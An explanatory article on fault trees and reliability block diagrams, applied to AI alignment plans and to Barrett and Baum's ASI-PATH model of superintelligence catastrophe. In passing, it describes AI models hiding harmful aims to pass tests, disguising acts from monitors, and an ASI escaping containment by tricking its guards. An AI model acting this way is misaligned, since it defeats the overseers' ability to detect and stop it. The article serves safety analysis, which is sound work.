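# Fault Trees and Reliability Block Diagrams for AI Alignment Plans

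## What fault trees and reliability block diagrams show

Fault trees and reliability block diagrams come from reliability engineering, the study of how and how often systems fail. Both show how a system's success or failure depends on its parts. A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome and works down to the failures that could cause it. A reliability block diagram shows which parts have to work for the system to do its job. Engineers developed fault trees for missiles and later applied them to aircraft and nuclear reactors. Both kinds of diagram can also describe a plan for keeping an AI system safe.

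Alignment plans are usually written in prose, which is vague about how measures combine. For example, "We train, test and monitor the system" could mean that any one of the three measures is enough to prevent harm, so harm occurs only if all three fail. It could also mean that all three are needed, so harm occurs if any one fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each measure fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Harm then occurs once in 1,000 times on the first reading and about 271 times in 1,000 on the second. Mixed readings are also possible, for instance that good training is enough alone but testing and monitoring only help as a pair. Drawing either diagram requires choosing one of these readings, which is a large part of the reason for drawing one.

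### Alignment plans and their safeguards

An alignment plan is a stated combination of safeguards meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The risk exists because developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the resulting aims may differ from those the developers intended. A safeguard is any one measure in the plan, and four kinds are common.

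Training methods are meant to give the system the right aims in the first place. Typically, people or another model rate the system's answers, and training shifts the system towards answers that get high ratings. This fails if the system learns to get high ratings without acquiring the aims the raters were looking for.

Before release, developers test the model with tasks meant to bring out dangerous abilities or bad conduct, and they hold it back if the results are bad. Testing fails as a safeguard when a flawed model passes, perhaps because no task exposed the flaw or because the model recognised the test and behaved well during it.

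Monitoring covers the system in use. Software, often a second AI model, checks what the system writes and does and flags anything suspicious for people to investigate. Monitoring fails when a harmful act raises no flag or raises one too late.

The power to halt is the operators' ability to stop the system, cut its access to other computers or go back to an earlier version. It fails if the stop command has no effect or if the people authorized to give the command never give it.

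### Events and gates

The unwanted outcome at the top of a fault tree is called the top event. The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) instructs analysts to work backwards from it, looking at each step only for the immediate causes of the current event. A tree has one top event and includes only the faults that contribute to it and that the analyst judges realistic, so it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

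The analyst traces causes back to basic events, the failures or conditions that the tree does not break down further. The analyst chooses where to stop, so "the monitor misses the act" may be a basic event in one tree and have its own branch of causes in another. Every event must be something that either happens or does not, so the tree would include "the monitor raises no flag within a minute of the act" rather than "monitoring is imperfect."

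Gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of those below it does. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat the other standard gates as special cases of these two, including the gate for k-out-of-n arrangements, which work if at least k of their n parts work.

An AND gate can represent two safeguards on an AI coding assistant that proposes commands for a company's servers. A monitor and an engineer each read every command before it runs, and either can block it. When the assistant proposes a command that would wipe a database, the top event, "the destructive command runs", occurs only if both the monitor and the engineer let the command through.

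The gate is different if commands run immediately and the safeguards act afterwards. The monitor reads the record of commands and sounds an alarm if it sees a destructive one, and an operator then cuts the assistant off. The top event is now "the assistant keeps running after a destructive command". It happens if either the monitor doesn't sound the alarm or the cut-off fails, so an OR gate joins the two failures. The company could truthfully claim two safeguards in both arrangements. But if each safeguard independently fails one time in ten, the pair at the AND gate fails 1 time in 100, while the pair at the OR gate fails 19 times in 100, more often than the monitor alone.

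Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for its managers and designers, contains a rule for choosing between OR and AND gates. If the lower event will cause the next higher event by itself, the analyst uses an OR gate. If it will not, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient for the higher event and uses an AND gate.

The words "by itself" apply only because the tree above takes the destructive command as given. A silent monitor does no damage when the assistant does nothing destructive. An analyst who wants the command in the tree puts it under an AND gate, together with the failure to stop the assistant. One of Boeing's own examples has this structure. A safety monitor detects a component's failure and prevents the disastrous effects, so the undesired event happens only if the component fails and the monitor has failed too.

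Stamatelatos and colleagues offer a second check, based on what the events mean. The events below an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it. For example, a valve may be shut because of a hardware fault, a human error, or a test. The events below an AND gate jointly cause the event above it, as when a spacecraft's power line goes dead because both fuel cells and the battery have failed. By this check, "the monitor stays silent" belongs under an OR gate because it is one way for the assistant to go on unstopped. In the first arrangement, "the monitor lets the command through" belongs under an AND gate because the engineer may still block the command.

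Once the gates are in place, an analyst can find the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event.

### Blocks in series and in parallel

In a reliability block diagram, each block stands for something that has to work, and the system succeeds if an unbroken path of working blocks runs from left to right. Blocks in series sit on the same line, so a single failed block breaks the path. Blocks in parallel sit on separate branches that split and rejoin, so the path holds as long as one branch does.

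Most real diagrams mix series and parallel arrangements. Stamatelatos and colleagues draw a fuel system that begins with a block for the fuel supply and ends with one for the motor. Two parallel branches connect these blocks, each with two valves in series. Fuel gets through if the supply and the motor work and at least one branch has both valves working.

In a block diagram of the coding assistant example, the monitor and the engineer are in parallel, because either can block a command. The alarm and the cut-off are in series, because stopping the assistant takes both.

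### Why the two diagrams are mirror images

A reliability block diagram shows how a plan succeeds, and a fault tree shows how it fails. Converting one into the other swaps "and" with "or", which is De Morgan's law. If a plan has two safeguards and either is enough, it succeeds when the first or the second works, and it fails only when the first and the second both fail. If the plan needs both safeguards, it succeeds when the first and the second both work, and it fails when the first or the second fails.

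| How the safeguards relate | Block diagram (success) | Fault tree (failure) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | Parallel | AND gate | Monitor and engineer, each able to block a command |
| The plan needs both | Series | OR gate | Alarm and cut-off |

"We need training and monitoring" calls for an OR gate, because the plan fails if either one fails. People often get this backwards, partly because the statement contains the word "and". An AND gate represents redundancy. IEEE's introduction, *Fault Tree Analysis*, explains that the gate models a design in which every replica must fail before the system does.

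Another reason is that "series" and "parallel" seem to describe order in time, whereas in a block diagram they describe whether safeguards can stand in for one another. A developer trains a model, then tests it, then monitors it, so the natural sketch is three boxes in a row. If each stage can catch what the earlier ones let through, the boxes belong on parallel branches instead.

The layout of the hardware can mislead in the same way, because the logic depends on the choice of top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider two failures of their fuel system: fuel does not flow when the motor needs it, and fuel flow will not shut off. If we ignore the supply and the motor, the first failure occurs only when both branches are blocked, and one valve stuck shut blocks a branch. The second occurs when either branch stays open, which requires both valves in that branch to be stuck open. Changing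 the top event therefore swaps the AND and OR gates, even though the hardware is the same.

The same is true of AI safeguards. If the top event is "a destructive command runs", the monitor and the engineer must both make a mistake, so their errors are inputs to an AND gate. If it is "a harmless command gets blocked", those inputs go to an OR gate because a mistake by either one is enough. A block diagram needs an equally precise definition of success.

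Since the two diagrams express the same logic, software can convert one into the other, though Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the converted version may be harder to follow than the original. They prefer to model failure rather than success, partly because people agree more readily on what counts as failure. For example, people could argue about whether a new aircraft that flies fast but burns too much fuel is a success, but not about whether it has crashed. The same seems true of alignment, where developers who disagree about whether a model is "aligned" may still agree on whether it deleted a database.

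### Origins, and the event tree

Fault trees came out of the American missile programme. Boeing traces the idea to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962. Ericson (1999) dates it to 1961 and credits H. Watson of Bell Labs, who developed it with A. Mearns for the Air Force to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing then applied the technique to the Minuteman programme and adapted it to aircraft. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, three trees were enough to give a complete overview of the missile system. The trees' top events were an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch.

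The nuclear industry had already tried something similar and failed. In 1953 General Electric, which ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, set out to estimate the probability of a disaster by breaking it into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Within eight months the company saw it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and nobody on the project understood both reactors and statistics. The Minuteman work revived the industry's interest.

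In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of accident risks at commercial reactors, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Nuclear News (2021), Rasmussen proposed using fault trees, the more powerful computers of the day and a growing stock of operating data. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. According to the study, the work took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. Bartel calls it the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and what consequences they would have.

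The study also made heavy use of a different diagram, the event tree. Its first appendix, the NRC's *Accident definition and use of event trees*, covers this method, and its second covers fault trees. An event tree works forward from an initiating event, for example a broken pipe that drains a reactor's cooling water. It forks at each question about what happens next, such as whether the emergency cooling works and, if it does not, whether the sprays and filters trap the radioactivity. Each path ends in its own outcome.

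For the coding assistant with the alarm and the cut-off, the initiating event is a destructive command running. If the alarm sounds and the cut-off works, the damage is brief. If the alarm sounds but the cut-off fails, the damage continues and people know about it. If the alarm never sounds, the damage continues and nobody knows. The fault tree did not distinguish the last two cases, because the assistant keeps running in both. An event tree does, which matters if one is much worse than the other.

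Analysts use event trees and fault trees together. Each path through an event tree is in effect an AND gate, since the initiating event and every later step must all happen. Fault trees then show how a particular step, such as the failure of the cut-off, could happen. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that a full assessment of a system like the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

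They recommend the backward method to an analyst who knows which outcome to avoid and wants to find its causes, and the forward method to one who has a list of possible causes and wants to find their consequences. Finding a complete set of accident sequences generally requires both. Even then, an analyst who looks only for failures can miss a hazard in which every part works as designed. Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such hazards by looking for unsafe commands and missing feedback.

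## Drawing the fault tree of an alignment plan

To draw a fault tree of an alignment plan, an analyst defines the top event, lists what has to happen for it to occur, chooses the gates, and stops at events that evidence could bear on. Stamatelatos and colleagues list eight steps for a complete analysis. In the first five, before drawing any gates, the analyst decides the purpose of the work, the top event, the scope, the level of detail, and ground rules such as how to name events.

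In this invented example, a company is about to release an AI model that will operate computer systems for customers including hospitals and power companies. According to its safety document, the company trains the model to pursue the aims its users intend, tests the model's behaviour and audits its internals before release, and afterwards monitors the model and can halt it. The auditors use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to look for harmful aims directly instead of inferring them from the model's behaviour.

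### Fixing the top event

"The AI causes a disaster" is too loose for a top event, because two people could disagree about whether it had happened in a given year. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to define the event by explicit criteria and, for a system failure, to begin with the criteria for success. If a cooling system succeeds when two of its three pumps run for 12 hours, it fails when at least two pumps either don't start or stop early. They also report that analysts have got the top event wrong surprisingly often because they never checked it with the person who would act on the results. An analyst in doubt should list several candidates and discuss them with that person.

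For an AI system, the criteria should specify the system, the period and the severity. In this example, the system is one version of the model together with the tools and accounts the company gives it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also models the risks of whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces. The period is the twelve months after release. "The probability of serious harm" means little without a period, since a model in use for ten years has more chances to cause harm than one in use for a week. The severity threshold comes from a California law, Senate Bill 53, which the same paper summarizes as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

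The full top event is therefore that, within twelve months of release, version 1 of the model causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage by pursuing harmful aims that its developers did not intend. A short name for this event is "serious harm from a deployed model with harmful aims."

The severity of the top event affects the shape of the tree as well as the numbers. If the top event were "the model leaks a patient's record", the tree would not include the halt, because the leak is over before anyone can react. Harm on the scale of the California threshold will often take the model longer to cause, which gives operators some chance to interrupt it.

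### Listing what has to happen

Stamatelatos and colleagues sum up the search for immediate causes as "think small". When no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it, not that the water company has cut the supply. The analyst moves back to the pipe only if no water is reaching the tap.

In the example plan, the immediate requirements for serious harm are that a model with harmful aims is in use and that nobody stops its harmful act in time. Such a model is in use if training left it with harmful aims and the checks before release missed them. The checks missed them if both the tests and the audit did. Nobody stops the act in time if the monitor fails to flag it, or flags it but the halt comes too late.

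```
Serious harm from a deployed model with harmful aims
AND
├── A model with harmful aims is in use
│   AND
│   ├── A: Training leaves such aims
│   └── The checks before release miss them
│       AND
│       ├── B: Behavioural tests miss them
│       └── I: An interpretability audit misses them
└── Nobody stops the harmful act in time
    OR
    ├── M: Monitoring fails to flag the act
    └── H: The halt comes too late
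```

In one line, Top = A and B and I and (M or H).

Small steps help an analyst avoid omissions. Stamatelatos and colleagues show this with a chain in which part D passes a signal to part E. If E gets no signal, either D received nothing or D received a signal and failed to pass it on. An analyst who jumps to "no input to D" misses the possibility that D itself failed. The halt in the example plan corresponds to D. An analyst who jumps from "nobody stops the act in time" to "the monitor fails to flag it" overlooks the operators who answer the alarm, and so leaves H out of the tree.

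The one-line version leaves out the events between the gates, but the drawing should include them. Stamatelatos and colleagues forbid connecting two gates without a named event between them, because this shortcut can be a sign that the analyst doesn't fully understand the system. They also want the analyst to define all the inputs to a gate before developing any of them.

The tree has no event for the model acting on its aims. This choice borrows from what Stamatelatos and colleagues call the No Miracles rule: if the normal working of a part would let a fault spread, the analyst assumes that the part works normally. For example, the analyst may not count on a customer's server crashing just as the model begins its harmful act. The tree similarly assumes that a released model with harmful aims acts on them within the twelve months, and that the act is serious enough to meet the threshold unless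 somebody stops it. Both assumptions make the top event look more likely than it is.

The tree also assumes that the company holds back any model that fails a check, which can err in the opposite direction by understating the risk. An analyst who doubts this assumption can add an event R, "the company releases the model despite a warning", which gives A and ((B and I) or R) and (M or H). A single management decision then bypasses both the tests and the audit. The example omits R to keep the tree small, but an analyst working on a real plan should write the assumption next to the tree so that readers can object to it.

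### Choosing the gates

Each gate in the drawing above comes from asking whether a safeguard that works would prevent the harm even if the others failed. If so, its failure goes under an AND gate with the failures of the others. If not, the safeguard has to be combined with another, and the analyst asks the same question about the two together.

If training works and everything else fails, the model has no harmful aims, so this kind of harm cannot occur. If only the tests or only the audit works, it reveals the aims and the company holds the model back. Each of these safeguards is enough alone, so A, B and I all go under AND gates.

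Monitoring and the halt work like the coding assistant's alarm and cut-off. Neither is enough alone, but together they stop the act even when training, tests and audit have all failed. M and H therefore go under an OR gate, and the event above that gate goes under an AND gate with the other failures.

The answers depend on what the company actually does, which its safety document may not specify. If the company audits only models whose test results look odd, and holds a model back only if the audit confirms a problem, then even a working audit won't stop a model that passes its tests cleanly. The checks would fail if either the tests or the audit failed, and the tree would be A and (B or I) and (M or H). In the example plan, the company audits every model and a bad result from either check blocks the release, so the AND gate is correct.

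### Deciding where to stop

Any of the five events could have causes of its own. The monitor might miss the act because the model disguised it, or because nobody had connected the monitor to a new tool. The analyst should stop at events we can learn about from a test, record or drill, since going further only adds events we have no evidence about.

According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts more often draw too much detail than too little. A valve has over a hundred parts, and a tree that shows them all makes the valve hard to see and requires data that hardly exist. But they insist on enough detail to reveal dependencies, such as two pumps that draw power from the same supply. A tree for an alignment plan should therefore not list every test question, but it should split an event if part of it also appears elsewhere in the tree, as when the same grader model scores the tests and runs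 the monitor.

Each short label in the drawing also needs a full statement to go with it. Stamatelatos and colleagues want that statement to give the fault and the conditions under which it occurs, even if this makes it wordy.

| Event | Full statement | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Training leaves version 1 with aims that would lead it to cause serious harm | Training smaller models in the same way and looking for such aims |
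| B | Given such aims, the tests before release do not reveal them | Running the tests on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden aims |
| I | Given such aims and clean test results, the audit does not reveal the aims | Auditing the deliberately flawed models that passed the tests |
| M | The model begins a seriously harmful act and the monitor raises no flag within a minute | Staging harmful acts and counting the flags |
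| H | The monitor flags the act within a minute, but operators stop the model only after the harm is done | Timed drills |

The word "given" follows another of the handbook's instructions. When one event under an AND gate changes the conditions for the next, the analyst defines the next event assuming the earlier one has happened. A model that reaches the end of the example company's checks with harmful aims has already passed the tests, perhaps because it is good at hiding those aims. Estimating I from an auditor's success rate on flawed models in general could therefore be too optimistic.

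### What the top event leaves out

The tree covers one route to serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes autonomous misalignment from harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment, and the example plan roughly addresses the first. If a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, the top event would not occur, because the harmful aims would be the criminal's. It also would not occur if the model, while trying to do what its users wanted, misread an instruction and shut down a power station.

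The tree partly covers organizational failure, since operators who hesitate can cause H. But it doesn't show that competition might lead the company to cut its tests short, which would make B more likely.

The wording also excludes damage that a model does while the company is still testing it, damage worth $900 million, which falls below the threshold, and damage by a later version, which might acquire harmful aims that version 1 never had. A company that cares about these cases needs further top events, each with its own tree, because safeguards that are strong against one may be useless against another. For example, the audit for harmful aims does nothing to stop the criminal. Even with these additions, the trees will cover only some scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such partial risk models may amount to lower bounds on the total risk.

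### The ASI-PATH model

Published trees of this kind are rare. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits a given class of AI risk. Some models of losing control to an AI have no gates. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a chain in which a superintelligent AI exists, makes bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. A chain like this doesn't show which safeguards would have to fail along the way. The paper also notes that discussions of sudden loss of control tend to focus less on concrete scenarios and risk models.

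Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a much fuller model, ASI-PATH, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It creates a more intelligent AI, which creates another, and so on until one is superintelligent. They call this process takeoff.

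The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an ASI. It occurs only if the ASI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world completely, and its actions are unsafe. Each of these two conditions requires three others, and all six must hold.

| For the ASI to gain a decisive advantage | For its actions to be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
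| People create a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely |

Not all of the six conditions under AND gates offer the protection they appear to. No safeguard can change whether takeoff is possible. Barrett and Baum also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nothing could deter an ASI with a decisive advantage. If he is right, the condition that deterrence fails always holds, and removing it from the tree would change nothing.

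The structure of the tree also depends on how the top event is defined. Barrett and Baum deliberately leave open what counts as a major global catastrophe, except that they assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control to an ASI is not catastrophic in itself. An analyst who thought otherwise would delete the right-hand column, and the three conditions on the left would be enough for catastrophe.

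Barrett and Baum break several of the six down further. A seed AI could have a novel design or emulate a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running that model. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete by adding catch-all boxes such as "other seed AI", though it is hard to see what evidence could bear on a box labelled "other".

Containment consists of limiting takeoff and containing an ASI that already exists. Takeoff limits can fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or in a soft one, which is slow enough that they could. Containment of an existing ASI fails if the developers never had any in place or if the ASI escapes, for example by tricking its guards. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* containment of the ASI fails, but in the next sentence they restate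 this as the AI taking off *and* nobody containing the result.

Those are different gates, and the second is correct. If takeoff limits hold, there is no ASI to contain, and if containment holds, a takeoff does not give the ASI a decisive advantage. Either safeguard is enough, so their failures belong under an AND gate. If each fails independently with an invented probability of 0.3, the combined probability of failure is 0.09 under AND and 0.51 under OR. People drawing a fault tree can still mix up the two gates when they write in prose.

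Barrett and Baum use repeating modules for human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. They distinguish attempts that rely on mathematical proof, attempts to bias the AI towards safe goals while it learns, and all other attempts. Under each kind of attempt is a module labelled X, which joins five kinds of failure with an OR gate: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these failures has a module Y under it, which uses another OR gate to separate failure before takeoff from failure during it. This part of the tree therefore has 30 events at the bottom (3 kinds of attempt × 5 kinds of failure × 2 periods).

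Reusing a module saves drawing, but it also copies any mistake in the module's logic. "Nobody makes the attempt" counts as a failure under all three approaches, so an AND gate must join the approaches. With an OR gate, the tree would count the developers as failing whenever they left one approach untried, even if another had worked.

Barrett and Baum also draw arrows from five possible interventions to the events they might influence. The interventions are review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and enforcement, in which some AIs keep others from gaining a decisive advantage. Each bottom event gets its own arrow because an intervention may work better on some events than on others. Review boards, for instance, might be more effective against a large, dedicated project than against an AI that emerges from existing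 networks.

They give no probabilities, explaining that many of the values are highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They still expect the diagrams to help people discuss the risk, see where the main uncertainties lie and decide which warning signs to watch for. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for building a risk model before quantifying it, because building the model reveals assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

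A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigned illustrative probabilities to the six conditions and multiplied them, since all the gates in the top layers are AND gates. It set three of the probabilities to 1 and based the other three on the opposing views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom's positions gave a 51% chance of catastrophe, Goertzel's gave 10%, and a weighted mix gave about 25%. Baum and his coauthors warn that they made the estimates with little effort and that the 25% is probably too high, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

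Their more durable result is that cutting an AI off from the world makes it harder for the AI to gain power but may also keep it from learning human values. Isolation would then make containment more likely to succeed, but it would also make the attempt to give the AI safe goals more likely to fail. An analyst who multiplied six separately estimated probabilities would miss this unless they adjusted both of the affected estimates.

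Parts of ASI-PATH reflect the debates of its time. Barrett and Baum drew heavily on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. They took from that literature the single seed AI, the division into hard and soft takeoff, brain emulation as one of two main routes, and the competing proposals to prove an AI's goals safe before launch or bias them during takeoff. None of the five interventions is a release test, an interpretability audit or a monitor that watches a model in use. Biasing, which means rewarding and punishing an AI as it learns, is less dated because it resembles training on human ratings. AI that improves AI also remains a concern. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

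### When nobody knows which gate is right

Barrett and Baum's second diagram for safe goals sorts the safety measures by when people take them. Before launch, developers could build four kinds of measures into the seed AI: ones that give it safe goals, ones that keep its goals stable as it improves itself, ones that keep it open to further training, and a catch-all. During takeoff, people could take other measures, such as training the AI as it learns. A lower gate joins the failures of the four built-in kinds, and an upper gate joins that group's failure to the failure of the measures taken during takeoff. Barrett and Baum label both gates "AND/OR?" because they could not tell whether the measures replace or require one another.

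They give a reason for each reading. At the lower gate, an AI that is open to training may not need safe or stable goals at launch, since people can adjust its goals later, which favours AND. But safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable, which favours OR. At the upper gate, an AI that is safe at launch might need nothing more during takeoff, which favours AND. But training during takeoff might work only if the developers built in openness to training, which favours OR.

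The choice of gate can greatly change the estimate. Suppose each of the four built-in measures fails independently with probability 0.3. Under AND, the group fails only if all four fail, with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. Under OR, it fails unless all four work, with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. The second figure is about 94 times the first, even though the measures are equally good in both cases. The disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel changed the estimate by a factor of five. This comparison is loose because all the inputs are rough or invented, but it suggests that experts could argue over the probabilities and miss a larger uncertainty in the gates.

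With two uncertain gates there are four possible trees. If the measures during takeoff also fail independently with probability 0.3, the attempt to make the AI's goals safe fails with these probabilities:

| | Upper gate AND | Upper gate OR |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower gate AND** | 0.0024 | 0.31 |
| **Lower gate OR** | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Before accepting all four, an analyst should check whether the uncertainty comes from the way the tree groups the measures. Barrett and Baum's four reasons don't conflict. Without the catch-all, they describe two routes to safe goals. One is to build in goals that are safe and stable. The other is to build in openness to training and then train the AI during takeoff. Either route is enough, but each needs both of its measures. The attempt therefore fails if (safe goals fail or stability fails) and (openness fails or training fails). If each failure has a probability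 of 0.3, the probability that the attempt fails is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26.

Sorting the measures by date had hidden this structure, because openness and training work together but one comes before launch and the other after it. Some doubt remains, because Barrett and Baum only say that these relationships *may* hold. A hard takeoff, for instance, would leave no time for training, which would close the second route and raise the probability of failure to 0.51. But researchers can investigate whether the second route exists, which they couldn't do with the choice between AND and OR.

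### Carrying both versions forward

If regrouping doesn't resolve a doubt about a gate, the analyst should keep both versions of the tree and carry each through the rest of the analysis, because picking one without saying so would discard information. Barrett and Baum suggest working through each combination of AND and OR, perhaps with a probability for each. Jackson and colleagues describe an emerging consensus at their workshop in favour of using several models with different structures. The analyst can be more confident in the result if the models agree, and learns which structural assumptions matter most if they diverge.

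Both versions also fit into one tree. The analyst adds a condition S, "the measures require one another", and writes that the group fails if all the measures fail, or if S holds and at least one measure fails. If q is the probability of S, and S is independent of the failures, the probability that the group fails is

P(all fail) + q × [P(at least one fails) − P(all fail)].

For the four measures above, this is 0.0081 + 0.75q. The result is 0.38 at q = 0.5 and 0.083 at q = 0.1, which is still about ten times the figure for a pure AND gate. An analyst who is 90% sure that the measures replace one another should therefore not use the AND figure, because most of the risk comes from the 10% chance that they don't.

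The combined figure should always appear with the two it came from, because S may well be the same for every AI system that relies on these measures. If the measures do require one another in every system, a developer that releases ten systems based on the combined figure of 0.083 would face 0.76 for each one.

The two versions can also call for different work. Under AND, making one of the four measures perfect brings the group's failure probability to zero, so it makes sense to put all the effort into the most promising one. Under OR, perfecting one measure only lowers the probability from 0.76 to 0.66, and the developers have to improve all four. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of a risk and still rank the interventions in the same order, and that agreement on the ranking may matter more for decisions than accuracy. Here the ranking depends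 on the gate, so research into how the measures interact could be more useful than better estimates of how often each one fails.

In the example plan, the doubtful gate was the one between the tests and the audit. If the company had not explained its procedure, the analyst would have kept two versions of the tree. The first would be A AND B AND I AND (M OR H), and the second would be A AND (B OR I) AND (M OR H). Faster halts help in both versions, but a better audit makes up for weak tests only in the first. The analyst would therefore have to ask which models the company audits before advising it to spend money on the audit.

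## Finding the smallest combinations of failures that defeat the plan

Once the tree is complete, an analyst can work out which combinations of failures are enough to cause the top event. In a small tree, these are often obvious from the drawing. They are harder to find when the same event appears in several branches. Those are the cases to worry about, because that event can defeat several safeguards at once.

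### Cut sets and path sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do the same. If a minimal cut set has only one event, that event is a single point of failure. A path set is a set of basic events with the guarantee that if none of them occurs, the top event cannot occur, even if all the others do. It is minimal if leaving out any of its events would lose that guarantee.

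*BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a small example about COVID-19 on building sites. The virus is present if an infected worker joins the team and nobody detects the infection, or if the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. These two pairs of events are the minimal cut sets. To keep the virus out, the managers must prevent at least one event from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 minimal path sets. One is {infected worker, failed disinfection}. If no infected worker joins and disinfection works, the site stays free of the virus even if the team uses an infected object and detection fails.

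Let E be the set of all basic events. For any subset S of E, let Φ(S) be 1 if the top event occurs when exactly the events in S occur, and 0 otherwise.

- C is a cut set if Φ(C) = 1. It is minimal if Φ(C′) = 0 for every smaller set C′ inside C.
- P is a path set if Φ(E without P) = 0. It is minimal if Φ(E without P′) = 1 for every smaller set P′ inside P.

These definitions assume that an additional failure never prevents the top event. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes a gas pipe that violates this assumption. If the pipe leaks and a safety valve fails to close, the escaping gas can explode. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it, and the pipe can burst if a relief valve also fails. The safety valve's failure therefore prevents the second accident. A tree for this pipe needs a NOT gate, and different software tools return different lists of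 sets for such a tree. The example plan has no such event, but a plan would have one if halting the model could cause the harm.

### Expanding the tree from the top

The standard algorithm for finding minimal cut sets is MOCUS, short for "method for obtaining cut sets". According to Rauzy's *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm* (2003), Fussell and Vesely proposed it in 1972, and many fault-tree tools still have it at their core.

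Jahanian lays the method out as a table that starts with a single row containing the top event. At each step the analyst replaces one gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate all go into the same row, because they must all happen. For an OR gate, the analyst makes a copy of the row for each input, because any one of them will do. When only basic events are left, every row is a cut set. For the example plan the steps are:

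| Gate replaced | Rows afterwards |
|---|---|
| Top event (AND) | harmful model in use, nobody stops the act |
| Harmful model in use (AND) | A, checks miss the aims, nobody stops the act |
| Checks miss the aims (AND) | A, B, I, nobody stops the act |
| Nobody stops the act (OR) | A, B, I, M |
| | A, B, I, H |

The minimal cut sets are {A, B, I, M} and {A, B, I, H}. On this drawing, serious harm takes four failures.

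The same expansion can be written as algebra, with a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR. The analyst needs four rules.

```
X·(Y + Z) = X·Y + X·Z     multiply out
X·X = X                   delete a repeated event
X + X = X                 delete a repeated set
X + X·Y = X               absorb a larger set
```

The last rule makes the sets minimal. If X alone causes the top event, then the combination of X and Y is redundant.

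Stamatelatos and colleagues apply these rules to a spacecraft thruster that keeps firing after it should have stopped. Their expansion has 40 products, five of which they wrote down twice, and it reduces to seven minimal cut sets of two events each. The duplicates don't affect the result because repeated sets drop out. An absorption is easier to miss. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) ends a worked example with seven supposedly minimal sets. Two of them, {B1, B2, B5, B6} and {B1, B2, B5, B7}, contain another set on the list, {B1, B2, B5}, so the correct number is five. Leaving such sets in makes the system appear to have more ways to fail than it does, though it doesn't hide any danger.

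### Why large trees need other methods

An analyst can expand the example plan by hand, but the number of minimal cut sets grows quickly with the size of the tree. Suppose a plan has ten safeguards under one AND gate and each can fail in five ways. Choosing one way for each safeguard gives 5¹⁰ minimal cut sets, or nearly ten million. In *The Boolean Algebra with Restricted Variables*, Caldarola and Wickenhäuser put the number for very complex, interconnected trees at more than 10⁷.

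One alternative is a binary decision diagram, which turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about basic events. Each path of answers ends in 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if it does not. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) explains that cut sets can be read off the diagram by following every path that ends in 1 and collecting the events answered "yes". Some of these sets are not minimal. Suppose the top event occurs if X occurs or if Y and Z both do, and the questions are about Y, Z and X, in that order. One path has yes for Y, no for Z and yes for X, which gives {X, Y} although X alone is enough. Software therefore has to remove the non-minimal sets in a further step.

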